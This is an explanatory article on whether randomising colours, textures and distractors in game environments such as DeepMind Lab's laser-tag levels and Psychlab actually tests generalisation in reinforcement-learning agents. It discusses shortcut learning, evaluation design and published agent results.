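# Do randomised colours, textures and moving distractors test generalisation in reinforcement-learning agents?

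## What these tests do, and three things a good score could mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from reward which actions to take. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. In these tests the observation is usually just an image, a grid of red, green and blue values. A neural network uses that image to choose an action, and the rule it follows is the agent's policy. Training adjusts the network so that actions that led to high reward become more likely, without anyone labelling the objects in the image or indicating which ones matter.

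A high score alone doesn't show what an agent has learned. An agent that does well in a shooting game may have learned to recognise opponents, or it may have learned to shoot at red patches. One way to find out is to randomly change how things look and check whether the score stays high. The best-known early example is in *DeepMind Lab* (Beattie, Leibo and colleagues, 2016), which introduced a 3D game platform of the same name. Two of the platform's laser-tag levels give opponents new colours and textures at the start of every episode, or round of play. Other tests swap backgrounds, play videos behind the scene or move irrelevant objects through it. Whether a good score on any of these tests shows generalisation, meaning skill that carries over to conditions outside the agent's training, depends on what changed and whether the agent had already trained with the same changes.

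### Why an agent may settle on colour

Suppose every opponent in a shooting game is red, nothing else is red, and each hit earns a point. The rules "shoot anything red" and "shoot opponents" then earn the same number of points, so the two can't be told apart by reward. A cue is any feature of the image that helps predict which action earns reward, such as the opponents' colour or outline in this game. A shortcut is a policy that relies on a cue that works in training but isn't part of the task, so it fails when the cue changes. For example, an agent that learned to shoot anything red would ignore blue opponents and fire at a red barrel.

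*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a network trained to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same placement. When position no longer matched the shape, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to go by position. At least three rules would have sorted the training pictures correctly: by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No test on pictures made the same way could have distinguished between these rules.

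When colour and outline work equally well, a network may use colour because it is easier to extract from the input. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the right answer, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. They built artificial data with two features, fixed the predictivity of the intended one at 90%, and made the other less reliable but larger in the input. When the less reliable feature was sufficiently more available, networks with nonlinear layers relied on it. Linear models showed little of this bias. In an image version, a standard vision network relied on the larger of two coloured shapes even when the smaller one predicted the right answer more reliably.

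Colour is about as available as a feature can be, because a network receives it directly as numbers but has to compute shape from the relations among many pixels. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) reports evidence for this from three kinds of network trained on images in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label equally well. All three relied on colour most, and two of them did no better than chance on the remaining cues.

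Those networks classified still images. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) give an example for agents trained by reward in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on 47 levels of the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, with reward for moving horizontally through the level. Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer in the corner of the screen and the clouds in the background, both of which change as the character advances. An agent that saw only the scoreboard reached the same training reward as one that saw the whole screen. Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised mean reward on unseen levels by about a tenth, from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs.

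A cue can cause this problem without always matching the task, though it may need to match it above some minimum rate. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained tool-using agents by reinforcement learning and found that reliance on superficial cues in the prompt largely disappeared once cue and task agreed less than about 80% of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) showed that chance also matters, since repeating the same training with a different random seed can change which objects a maze agent goes for.

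Appearance randomisation weakens the correlation between how things look and reward. The tester draws colours, textures or lighting at random and leaves the task unchanged. If opponents can be any colour, "shoot anything red" stops working. Other tests add distractors, which are visible, often moving things that have no bearing on the task, such as red leaves blowing across the arena. These give the agent more to ignore but remove no cues. A randomly chosen video playing behind a robot arm is a distractor in the strict sense. Opponents running about in a laser-tag arena are not distractors, since hitting them is the task. Sonic's clouds are a doubtful case, because their motion tracks progress.

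### A fixed task and a changing renderer

*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a task by its states s, its actions a, the dynamics P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of each next state, and the reward r(s, a). None of these depends on how anything looks. A renderer O_ξ then turns each state into an image, where ξ stands for the visual setting, such as the wall colour or lighting. Changing ξ changes the pixels, often drastically, but not the opponent's position or the reward for a hit, so the visual setting can affect the score only by changing what the policy does in each state.

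Write J(π; ξ) for the expected return of policy π, the (usually discounted) total of reward in an episode, under visual setting ξ. For a distribution D of settings,

J(π; D) = the average of J(π; ξ) over settings ξ drawn from D.

The generalisation gap is the performance lost between training and test:

gap(π) = J(π; D_train) − J(π; D_test).

The gap between training and test scores is useful but easy to misread. An agent that scores 20 in training and 15 in the test has a gap of 5, while a useless agent that scores 2 in both has a gap of zero. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a policy acting at random will probably have a gap of zero, and they recommend using the gap alongside test performance, never in place of it.

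If training draws a fresh random colour every episode and the test draws from the same range, D_train and D_test are the same distribution, so the gap is zero by definition, whatever the agent has learned. The gap becomes informative if training uses a limited set of looks. Song and colleagues define it this way, as the average over n sampled training versions minus the average over the full distribution, so it measures how far the agent has overfitted to those n versions.

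The survey by Kirk and colleagues also gives the standard terms. A context is whatever fixes one version of an environment, such as a level number or a list of colours. Contexts can vary the starting states, the dynamics, the observations or the reward, and a visual setting is a context that changes only the observations. Zero-shot means that the agent faces the test contexts with no further training. The survey defines a benchmark as an environment together with a choice of training and test contexts, so we can't tell what a level with randomly coloured opponents tests until we know which colours the agent trained on.

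### Three claims, and the evidence each one needs

A good score under randomised appearance might support any of the following, in increasing order of ambition.

1. The no-cue claim: the agent can do the task without the randomised cue.
2. The new-values claim: the agent copes with values of that cue that it never met in training.
3. The carry-over claim: the agent's skill survives other changes, whether in another visual property or in the rules, the layout or the goal.

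A same-distribution test, which draws its random looks from the same range as training, is enough for the no-cue claim. If colour carries no information about where the opponents are, an agent that hits them far more often than chance must be using something else. The relevant measure is the score itself, for the reason just given about the gap.

A good score still supports only a modest claim. If the range holds only ten looks, an agent could in effect memorise all ten and shoot anything that matches one. Kirk and colleagues say of a parallel case, an endless supply of randomly generated levels, that such a protocol "does not test for zero-shot generalisation beyond avoiding memorising". We also can't tell from the score what the agent uses in place of the randomised features. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) says that the usual evaluations of shortcut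 removal confirm that a model avoids a known shortcut, but leave open whether it now uses features that belong to the task. And a tester can randomise only the cues they have thought of. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in wall colour, but were in fact smelling the paint.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, works out what happens to the remaining cues when one is randomised, using a deliberately simple model, a linear classifier with one intended feature and several shortcuts. With unlimited data, a feature that agrees with the right answer a fraction ρ of the time gets a weight of ln(ρ / (1 − ρ)). A feature randomised in training gets a weight of zero, and the other weights stay the same. Suppose shape is right 90% of the time, colour 85% and a way of moving 95%, which gives weights of about 2.2, 1.7 and 2.9. If movement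 points to the wrong answer and the other two point to the right one, the total is 2.2 + 1.7 − 2.9 = 1.0, and the classifier answers correctly. If colour is randomised in training, the total falls to 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7, and the classifier gets the same case wrong because colour no longer helps shape outweigh movement.

Researchers call this the Whac-a-Mole effect. It is not an argument against randomising, because Alavi also proves that accuracy on the worst group of cases never falls as randomisation covers more shortcuts. But a model that succeeds without colour may still rely just as heavily on some other shortcut. The proof covers linear classifiers, not agents, though deep networks trained on images also showed the predicted pattern.

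A more targeted test makes the cue conflict with the task. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), which studies robot policies that follow spoken or written instructions, pairs each task in training with an irrelevant visual cue, then swaps the pairings for testing. It counts how often the policy attempts the task suggested by the cue instead of the one in the instruction. The equivalent in the shooting game is to place a blue opponent next to a red barrel. An agent that gets confused and an agent that reliably shoots the barrel would both score badly, but reliably shooting the barrel also shows which shortcut the agent took.

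The new-values claim needs a held-out test, which keeps some looks out of training. For example, an agent could train with every colour except green and then be tested with green. The difficulty depends on how the new look relates to the ones in training. Colour is continuous, so an unseen orange may lie between a familiar red and a familiar yellow, which Kirk and colleagues call interpolation, or outside the trained range, which they call extrapolation. Textures form a list with nothing between stripes and dots, so an unseen texture always counts as extrapolation, and of the hardest kind in their ranking. An intermediate case is a new combination of familiar values, such as testing on red dots after training on red stripes and blue dots.

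If the agent passes with green, it may still be following a colour rule, only a broader one, such as "shoot whatever stands out from the grey walls". Repainting the walls would test for that rule, but held-out hues do not, because they still stand out from the grey.

That would already be a test on a different axis, as the carry-over claim requires. An axis is one property that a tester can vary alone, such as background, lighting or camera angle. *VIGOR* (2026), for example, evaluates agents under seven types of visual change, including changes to the agent's body colour, background colour, background video and camera position. On one set of control tasks, it scores each type separately at two levels of difficulty. Layout, rules and goals are non-visual axes. Carry-over to each axis is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Kirk and colleagues warn that improving generalisation in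 some settings could harm it in others.

They also list 55 environments suitable for such tests. Of these, 29 vary the observations, but only 10 of those 29 vary nothing else. In the other 19, a drop in score might come from the new appearance, the new layout or both.

The three claims are ordered by ambition, but a more ambitious claim doesn't imply the less ambitious ones. An agent could solve new mazes and still fail to find the goal when its colour changes.

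### Randomising in training and randomising in the test

Randomising colours to train an agent is different from randomising them to test it, even though the same code can do both. The training method is called domain randomisation. Kirk and colleagues describe its aim as training on a range of conditions wide enough to include the test conditions. Roboticists use it to transfer policies from simulation to real robots, and it sometimes makes a large difference. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) reports success rates of only 5–20% when training left it out.

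Randomisation is most revealing as a test when the agent has not trained with it. Random colours are a held-out test for an agent that trained only on red opponents, but they become a same-distribution test if the agent trains on random colours first. That training will very likely raise the score and may well make a better agent, but the score is then evidence about the no-cue claim rather than the new-values claim. Geirhos and colleagues' first condition for a good test of generalisation is a clear shift between training and test data, and training on random colours removes that shift.

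*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) uses randomisation in training and tests generalisation separately. Its networks had to name shapes whose texture usually indicated the answer. With ordinary training, a small network scored 89.4% on images where texture and shape agreed and 5.6% on images where they conflicted. Another network of the same type, which began its training on random textures, scored 87.7% and 81.2%. The conflicting images were the test of generalisation, since the network that had learned texture scored slightly higher on the matching images.

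## DeepMind Lab's laser-tag levels with randomly coloured bots

DeepMind Lab is a 3D platform built on the engine of the shooting game *Quake III Arena*, and its laser-tag levels play much like that game. The agent sees the arena in first person and can move, jump, look around and fire a gadget at bots, which are opponents controlled by the game's code. Each bot has a shield, and the agent earns a reward of 1 each time it tags a bot by reducing its shield to zero. Beattie and colleagues released four of these levels, two of which, lt_horseshoe_color and lt_space_bounce_hard, recolour their bots every episode.

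The designers write that randomising the bots' colours "prevents agents from relying on colour for bot detection", which corresponds to the no-cue claim. They also wanted all four levels, including the two without recoloured bots, to test aiming, planning, strategy and whether agents could cope with many independently moving objects, meaning the bots and the projectiles from gadgets. The new-values claim would require keeping some colours out of training, which the description does not mention.

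Czarnecki, Jayakumar and colleagues (2018) trained agents on the horseshoe level in *Mix & Match*, which describes the level as a wide, horseshoe-shaped room with six bots. Seven gadgets in the middle, five Orbs and two Discs, make tagging more efficient for an agent that picks them up. The other recoloured level, lt_space_bounce_hard, has pits that the agent must jump over.

A score on either level therefore depends on much more than recognising bots, because the agent also has to find them, hit them while they move and use the gadgets well. The mix of training tasks matters too. When Czarnecki and colleagues trained a single agent on a maze level and two laser-tag levels at once, it concentrated on the maze, where reward came easily, and did comparatively poorly at laser tag. Its laser-tag scores alone could have been mistaken for a sign of poor vision.

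### What the published scores cover

For these levels, Beattie and colleagues report only how fast the game runs, not how well agents score. The level lt_space_bounce_hard ran at 866 frames per second on a graphics processor at 84 × 84 pixels, with an agent taking random actions. For learning results, they refer readers to earlier papers that used the platform.

*Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) uses Labyrinth, an early version of DeepMind Lab, and introduces an agent called UNREAL. UNREAL extends A3C, a method in which many copies of an agent play in parallel and update a shared network. It gives the network extra things to learn from the same experience. The agent learns which actions most change the pixels in each part of the image, predicts the next reward from three recent frames, and replays recent experience to improve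 its estimates of future reward.

On a scale where 100% is an expert human player's score, UNREAL averaged 87% over 13 levels and A3C averaged 54%. The medians were 92% and 45%. Jaderberg and colleagues say the mean more than doubled, but only the median did. UNREAL scored 116% on the laser-tag level lt_hallway_slope.

We can learn little about recoloured bots from these figures. Eleven of the 13 levels are mazes or fruit-gathering tasks. The other two are laser-tag levels, and only the horseshoe level has recoloured bots. The text gives no human-scale score for that level, and the per-level chart shows only how UNREAL compared with A3C. We can't work out the score from the average either, because moving one level from 0% to 100% would raise the average by only 7.7 points. An agent that never tagged a bot in the horseshoe level would still reach 87% overall if it averaged about 94% on the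 other twelve.

The 116% can't be taken as a result for recoloured bots, because the paper doesn't describe the bots in lt_hallway_slope as recoloured. Even if there were a score for the horseshoe level, comparing the two wouldn't isolate the effect of colour, because the hallway level has a sloped arena that forces the agent to look up and down. Comparing the horseshoe level with lt_chasm would be no better. According to Czarnecki and colleagues, the chasm level has four bots rather than six, different gadgets, and a drop that costs the agent a point whenever it falls in.

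Jaderberg and colleagues' scores are also limited as evidence because they come from training episodes. The team trained agents with 50 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and averaged the last 100 episodes of the three best runs at each point in training. Czarnecki and colleagues likewise averaged 30 recent training episodes. Both are same-distribution tests, so even an excellent score on the horseshoe level would support at most the no-cue claim.

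### The comparisons that would isolate colour

A tester could find out how much colour matters in the horseshoe room by training one agent against bots that always look the same and another against bots with random looks, then testing both agents under both conditions. The rest of the level would stay the same.

If the agent trained on fixed colours did much worse against randomly coloured bots, that would show that agents learn the colour shortcut in this level when they can. If its score barely changed, the randomisation would be preventing a shortcut that agents don't take there anyway, perhaps because the bots' outlines or movements are easy enough to spot. The agent trained on random colours would also need testing against bots with fixed colours. If it scored much lower than the agent trained on those colours, learning to do without colour would have made it worse at the fixed-colour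 version.

Neither comparison would test new colours, which would take a held-out test.

None of these controls appears in the platform paper, in Jaderberg and colleagues' paper or in *Mix & Match*. Someone may have run them elsewhere, but the best-known results on the level do not include them.

DeepMind later added held-out tests to the platform for other tasks, but the change log, Google DeepMind's *Releases* (2020), lists none for laser tag. Two room-based tasks arrived in February 2018 with separate training and test versions, while the four laser-tag levels in the same release had one version each. In 2019 the developers added a setting for levels that agents should not train on, along with memory tasks whose names end in "holdout_interpolate" and "holdout_extrapolate".

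Colour may still help within an episode, because the game randomises the bots' appearance only when a new episode starts. An agent with a memory could recognise its first bot by outline or movement, tag it, link the reward to the bot's colour, say green, and look for green things until the episode ends. If each bot has its own colour, the agent would have up to six colours to learn.

UNREAL has the memory and inputs it would need to do this. Its network includes an LSTM, which carries information from one step to the next and receives the agent's latest action and reward along with the processed image. Czarnecki and colleagues' agents had the same inputs. In one of their experiments, agents began with a simpler network that had no memory and could shift gradually to one with an LSTM. In the run they show for the horseshoe level, the agent did shift, but much later than on the maze levels.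 They suggest that laser tag depends heavily on quick reactions, and that memory becomes useful late because of the gadgets and the number of opponents. Remembering colours could be part of that, but the experiment didn't test for this. One way to test it would be to change the bots' colours halfway through an episode and check for a temporary drop in the rate of tags.

### "Shoot the odd colour"

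An agent could also use colour without remembering anything, by shooting at any colour the walls don't have. Suppose the possible colours fall into 64 equally likely bins and the walls use eight of them. A bot's random colour would then fall outside the wall palette 87.5% of the time (56/64), so this rule would pick out the bot that often. The rule "shoot red", where red is one bin, would pick it out only about 1.6% of the time (1/64).

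If the six bots in the horseshoe room drew their colours independently, an average of 5.25 would stand out from the walls, and the chance of all six blending in would be about four in a million. If they shared one colour, all six would stand out in seven-eighths of episodes and none would in the rest. The published descriptions don't specify which method the level uses, but on average the rule works equally well either way.

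The rule would be less reliable in the real level. Jaderberg and colleagues describe walls and floors that shimmer and pulse, so the colours to avoid change, and the agent might also fire at gadgets and projectiles. These shots would waste only time, since the published reward scheme for the level lists no penalty for a miss. An agent that fires at too many things could therefore still collect a lot of reward.

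As with the grey walls, held-out colours wouldn't expose this rule, but painting the bots in wall colours would. In the example, the rule's success rate would fall from 87.5% to zero. An agent that recognises bots by their outline should lose less, but it would probably still lose something, because camouflage also makes outlines harder to see. Scores from human players against the same camouflaged bots would help the tester judge how much of the drop comes from the pictures being harder.

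Random colours and textures also leave other cues intact.

- Motion: bots move around the arena while the walls stay put, even if their surfaces shimmer.
- Outline: the descriptions mention new colours and textures but no change in body shape.
- Size: a bot at a given distance takes up about the same amount of the image whatever its colour.
- Position: bots stand or jump above the floor, and they may gather around the gadgets in the middle of the room.

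Some of these are good ways to recognise a bot. An agent that had learned the outline could use it in a new arena, and most people would say it had learned what the designers wanted. Relying on position is more doubtful, because an agent that learned to aim where bots usually appear in the horseshoe room could score well there and then fail in a room of another shape. Counting tags does not show which of these an agent has learned. DeepMind researchers later gave UNREAL isolated visual tasks, which test more directly what it can see.

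### A zero-shot test with familiar colours in a new pairing

In *DARLA*, Higgins, Pal and colleagues (2017) ran a different kind of colour test in DeepMind Lab, one whose test conditions differed from those in training. Their agent had up to 60 seconds to collect objects in a room with green or pink walls. It gained a point for each can or balloon and lost one for each hat or cake. Each room held either hats and cans or cakes and balloons.

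During training with reward, the agent met hats, cans, cakes and balloons in the green room, but only cakes and balloons in the pink one. In the zero-shot test, the pink room contained hats and cans. An agent that had learned the value of a can in any room should keep collecting cans, but one that had learned to approach a can against a green wall as a single visual pattern might not recognise a can in the pink room.

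The agent had already seen pink walls and cans, so only the combination is new in this test, and Higgins and colleagues therefore count it as interpolation. The test is still harder than the published laser-tag evaluations, which included no new combinations.

Their agent, DARLA, learns to see before it learns to act. An encoder network compresses each image x into 32 numbers, z, and a decoder network tries to rebuild the image from them. In the DeepMind Lab version, training maximises

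−‖J(x̂) − J(x)‖² − β · D_KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)),

where x̂ is the rebuilt image and J stands for the features that another, already trained network extracts from an image. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. In the second, q(z | x) is the distribution over z that the encoder produces for image x, and p(z) is a fixed distribution in which the 32 numbers are independent of one another. D_KL measures how far apart the two distributions are, and β sets how heavily the difference counts. A higher β leaves the encoder less room for detail and tends to make it store separate properties in separate numbers, such as wall colour in one and object type in another. Researchers call such a representation disentangled.

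Higgins and colleagues had first tried comparing the images pixel by pixel. When β was high enough to separate the properties, the objects disappeared from the reconstructions. Information that takes up few pixels is easily lost under such a penalty, and here that information determined the reward. Comparing features instead of pixels kept the objects in the reconstructions.

After this stage, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a policy on its output with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. If the encoder represents wall colour as a separate number in its output, the policy can learn to ignore that number.

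DARLA did better than the baseline agents in the zero-shot tests. Higgins and colleagues give the median improvement across tasks and algorithms as 2.7 times in one place and 270.3% in another. That median includes tests with a robot arm, so it isn't a figure for the pink room alone. DARLA also generalised significantly better than versions that saw the same images but learned a less disentangled representation, so extra images alone can't explain the result. Across encoders, the degree of disentanglement correlated with the score in the DeepMind Lab test (r = 0.6).

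UNREAL did worse than plain A3C in the pink-room test, although it had been well ahead, by 87% to 54%, on the 13 levels in Jaderberg and colleagues' paper. The two results come from different tasks, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it is a good reason not to assume that an agent that scores highly under training conditions will also handle changed colours well.

DARLA's policy transferred zero-shot, but it relied on an encoder trained on a wider range of scenes. Before any training with reward, the encoder was trained on images of every type of object in both rooms, though never hats and cans together in the pink one. Its training therefore included cans against pink walls, while the policy's did not. This was deliberate, because the encoder can't learn that wall colour and object type are independent if each type of object always appears with the same wall colour.

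Training the encoder with reward could also undo the benefit. When Higgins and colleagues let A3C keep adjusting the encoder while it learned the task, zero-shot performance fell significantly in every test. The same change did not harm an agent trained with another algorithm, DQN, which performed very well, and they did not explain the difference.

A simulated robot arm task, in which the arm had to reach for an object, tested truly new colours. The object's colour changed every training episode, but the simulator rejected any colour close to one of the ten held-out values used in the test. The claim about new values needs this sort of test. However, the test also moved the camera to new positions and angles, so its score doesn't isolate the effect of colour.

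### More bots, more clutter and more targets

The designers also wanted to test robustness to many moving objects. This is hard to do with bots that are targets as well as clutter, because adding more of them makes the scene more confusing but also gives the agent more chances to score.

As a rough model, write the expected score with n bots as

S(n) = E(n) × q(n),

where E(n) is the number of chances to tag a bot in an episode and q(n) is the share of them that the agent takes. More bots should raise E(n). If clutter confuses the agent, they should also lower q(n). The score gives only the product, so it can rise even while the agent is getting worse at picking out each bot.

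Scores from a later set of levels show how much this can matter. DMLab-30, a collection of 30 DeepMind Lab tasks, has four laser-tag levels, with one or three opponents on a small or a large map. The table gives scores for humans, for random play and for the agent IMPALA, from *IMPALA* (2018). The last column gives the range of scores over six later runs of four agents, trained for 100 million to 10 billion steps.

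| Level | Human | Random play | *IMPALA* agent | Six later runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One opponent, large map | 12.7 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Three opponents, large map | 18.6 | −0.2 | 4.1 | −0.1 to 32.2 |
| One opponent, small map | 18.6 | −0.1 | 2.5 | −0.1 to 31.8 |
| Three opponents, small map | 31.5 | −0.1 | 11.3 | 0.4 to 57.2 |

Humans scored higher with three opponents than with one on both maps, and 46% higher on the large map. If three times as many opponents gave people three times as many chances to score, they took only about half as large a share of them, possibly because of clutter. But if they had only 46% more chances, they took the same share as before and clutter had no effect. The table gives no evidence for one explanation over the other. The model is also only approximate for these levels, because random play scores slightly below zero, so the levels must subtract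 points for something.

The agents' results are even harder to interpret as a measure of robustness to clutter. On the large map with one opponent, all six later runs scored about zero, while the best of them reached 32.2 with three opponents. The levels with one opponent should be the easiest, since they have the least cluttered view. The specialist agents in *IMPALA*'s comparison show a similar pattern, scoring 19.1 with three opponents on the small map and just below zero on the other three levels.

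A likely explanation is that the agents had too little to learn from. An agent that starts by acting at random has to tag someone by luck before it receives any reward, and on a large map a single opponent will seldom be in view. One of the six runs supports this explanation, scoring 31.8 against a lone opponent on the small map, well above the human 18.6, but 0.0 against a lone opponent on the large map. Agents of this design can evidently learn to hit a single opponent when there is less space to search, so their difficulty on the large map seems to have been finding the opponent often enough.

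More training helped the agent against three opponents on the large map, but not against one. With three opponents, a later version of the IMPALA agent scored −0.1 after 100 million steps, 10.4 after one billion and 32.2 after ten billion. With one opponent, it had too little to learn from and stayed at about zero throughout. A score near zero on the one-opponent level is therefore almost no evidence of whether the agent could recognise a bot in front of it.

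A designer could test clutter separately by keeping the number of bots constant and adding moving objects that the agent can't tag and that don't get in its way. The chances to score would then stay roughly the same, so a lower score would be clearer evidence of distraction.

It is also unclear whether these four levels recolour their bots. The change log lists the levels by name but doesn't describe their bots. The names don't mention colour, but neither does the name of lt_space_bounce_hard, which does recolour its bots. Checking the level scripts would settle this. If the bots' appearance is fixed, an agent could have earned even the 57.2 by learning what colour to shoot.

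## Psychlab: the laser-tag agent given separate tests of vision

A laser-tag score mixes several skills, so two agents could reach the same score with quite different strengths. *Psychlab* (Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a general problem with rich 3D levels. They call on several abilities at once and can usually be solved in more than one way, so a good score doesn't show which abilities an agent has. People are just as hard to assess this way. Google DeepMind's *Open-sourcing Psychlab* gives the example of a shopper who comes home without something on their list, and who may have searched the shelves badly or forgotten the item.

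Psychologists avoid the problem with experiments that each isolate one ability. Psychlab recreates such experiments inside DeepMind Lab, so agents that play laser tag can take them without changes to their design. Leibo and colleagues tested UNREAL, the agent that Jaderberg and colleagues had trained on mazes and laser tag.

### A virtual screen and a staircase

In Psychlab the agent stands in front of a large virtual monitor and answers by looking at something on it. Each trial begins when the agent looks at a red cross in the centre of the screen. The agent earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Leibo and colleagues also tried penalties for wrong answers and small rewards for intermediate actions such as finding the cross, but these made learning slower and less stable. The agent completes as many trials as it can in an episode of 10,800 steps, which is three minutes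 at the speed a human plays.

A staircase procedure adjusts the difficulty to the agent's performance. If the current level is c, the next trial is equally likely to come from level c, level c + 1, or a level picked at random between 1 and c. The level goes up when the agent answers at least 75% of the trials at level c + 1 correctly, and goes down when it answers fewer than half of the trials at level c correctly. Every episode starts at the easiest level. During training, the procedure also works as a curriculum, because hard trials become common only once the agent can do easier ones.

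The results give a psychometric curve, which plots accuracy against one property of the stimulus, such as its size or contrast. In a test with two possible answers, the curve is usually S-shaped, rising from about 50% accuracy when the stimulus is too small or faint to make out towards 100%. The threshold is the stimulus value at which accuracy passes a chosen level, often 75%. Thresholds are easier to use than average rewards because they are in the units of the stimulus. If an agent can recognise objects only above a certain size, it is unsuitable for tasks with smaller ones. A flat curve means the property made no difference, either because the agent always succeeded or because it was guessing throughout.

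### What UNREAL learned to do

To measure acuity, Leibo and colleagues trained UNREAL to report which way the gap faces in a Landolt C, a ring with a small opening used in eye tests. UNREAL's accuracy curve was S-shaped, like a human's, but its acuity was worse, even when the human saw the same 84 × 84 pixels. The image therefore contained enough information to do better, and Leibo and colleagues suggest that UNREAL's network may lose some of it when its early layers shrink the image. In the contrast test, UNREAL was less accurate than the human at moderate contrasts but more accurate at the lowest ones.

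UNREAL could recognise larger forms despite its weak acuity. In another test, it had to distinguish randomly placed dots from a Glass pattern, in which pairs of dots line up along concentric circles. UNREAL and the human both passed the 75% threshold when about half of the pattern was intact, and both failed when each pair had one white dot and one black dot. The program can generate endless new patterns, so UNREAL couldn't have succeeded by memorising them.

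UNREAL was also almost perfect at visual search, the task of finding a target among other items. When the target differs from everything else in colour alone, or in orientation alone, people find it equally fast however many items there are. When only the combination of colour and orientation identifies the target, such as a pink vertical bar among pink horizontal bars and vertical bars of other colours, each extra item adds about 50 milliseconds to people's reaction time, according to Google DeepMind. Extra items did not slow UNREAL in any of the three versions. Its network applies the same filters everywhere in the image at once, so it doesn't have to check items one by one.

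Colour alone doesn't identify the target in the combination search, so an agent can't use it as a shortcut. UNREAL's success shows that an agent with its design can learn to combine colour with another feature when the reward requires it. It also shows that a crowded screen needn't slow the agent down, although the items in this test don't move.

A simpler pointing task showed that size strongly affects what UNREAL learns. The agent had to look at a letter E in one of two places, and it learned much faster when the letter was large. Leibo and colleagues think the cause may be weight sharing, the use of the same filters across the whole image. During training, each position in the image contributes to the change in a filter's weight:

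Δw ∝ Σₚ δₚ xₚ,

where xₚ is the input to that weight at position p and δₚ is the error signal there. A letter twice as tall and twice as wide covers four times as many positions. If each contributes about equally, the change in the weight is four times as large, so the network learns faster from the same number of trials.

Another possible explanation is that large letters were easier to hit by accident. Psychlab can register a response when the centre of the agent's gaze enters an object's area. If that area grew with the letter, an untrained agent would have collected more early rewards with large letters. Changing the letter's size while keeping that area constant would separate the two explanations.

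The effect of size can lead to a worse policy. In another version of the task, the screen showed a target worth 2 points and a lure worth 1, and looking at either ended the trial. When the two were the same size, UNREAL tended to learn to choose the target. When the lure was larger, it tended to settle on the lure and so gave up half the available reward. Hermann and colleagues' image networks showed a similar preference for larger shapes, and randomising colours would not prevent it.

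### Many moving bots and tracking several objects

UNREAL performed at chance on the remaining three tests, whatever the difficulty.

- Motion discrimination: the agent sees a cloud of moving dots and reports which way most of them are going. The experimenter varies the share of dots that move together.
- Change detection: the agent sees a group of coloured shapes, then a second group after a delay, and reports whether anything has changed.
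- Multiple-object tracking: several identical circles move around the screen. At the start, some of them briefly change colour to mark them as targets. At the end, one circle changes colour and the agent reports whether it was a target.

Most people can track four or five objects. Leibo and colleagues conclude that UNREAL had considerable difficulty learning to combine information over time, even though its LSTM gives it memory.

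This result is consistent with UNREAL's 116% on a laser-tag level, because laser tag doesn't require much tracking. The designers meant such levels to test how agents cope with many moving objects, but that could mean either not being confused by the objects or keeping track of them. Every bot is worth the same, so an agent can tag whichever one is nearest its line of fire and forget the others. Remembering which bot it has already damaged might help, but the agent can earn plenty of reward without knowing whether the bot in view is one it saw two seconds earlier.

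In the multiple-object tracking task, the targets lose their special colour before the agent has to answer and then look exactly like the other circles, so the agent can identify them only by following their movements. This controls appearance more tightly than the recoloured laser-tag levels, where a bot keeps its colour throughout an episode.

The tracking result shows that an agent of this design can do well at laser tag and still fail to learn to track several objects, even when it is rewarded for tracking. A high laser-tag score is therefore poor evidence that an agent can track several objects.

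To use a bot's colour as a shortcut within an episode, an agent would have to remember the colour and compare it with what it sees later. Psychlab's change-detection task requires a similar comparison, and UNREAL failed to learn it, which makes this shortcut a little less likely. The evidence is weak because laser tag offers many chances to use a remembered colour and, unlike change detection, doesn't require comparing whole groups of shapes.

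### A larger image of the target

The pointing results suggested a way to improve UNREAL at laser tag. If it learns faster about large objects, enlarging the important ones should help. These are usually near the centre of the view, because the agent has to aim at them.

Leibo and colleagues therefore gave UNREAL a simple version of the fovea, the central part of the retina, where human vision is sharpest. They rendered the game at 168 × 168 pixels and reduced each image to 84 × 84 by dropping rows and columns, with more dropped towards the edges. If O is the original image and F the reduced one, with coordinates measured from the centre, then

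F(u, v) = O(σ(u), σ(v)),

where σ is an increasing function with σ(−u) = −σ(u). It rises slowly near the centre, so the agent sees most of the pixels there, and steeply towards the edges, where it skips many. An object at the centre can appear up to twice as tall and twice as wide as in an ordinary 84 × 84 image, at the cost of detail in the surroundings. The network receives the same number of pixels as before, so its design doesn't need to change.

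The scores rose on all eight laser-tag levels. If the fovea made no difference and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all eight would rise only once in 256 times. The rules, bots and network were the same, which suggests that the small size of the bots in the image had been limiting UNREAL's scores.

The fovea added detail as well as making the bots larger. With the game rendered at 168 × 168, a distant bot that was a few blurred pixels may gain a recognisable outline, and the agent can judge more precisely how far its aim is from the bot. To test the effect of size alone, a researcher could render the game at 84 × 84 and stretch the centre of that image, which would make the bots larger without adding detail. If the scores rose just as much, size would be the likely cause.

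Whichever explanation is right, the experiment shows how much a laser-tag score can depend on things unrelated to colour. An agent might score badly against randomly coloured bots simply because they look small on its screen. A later agent might score better because it sees them larger, even if it is no better at ignoring colour.

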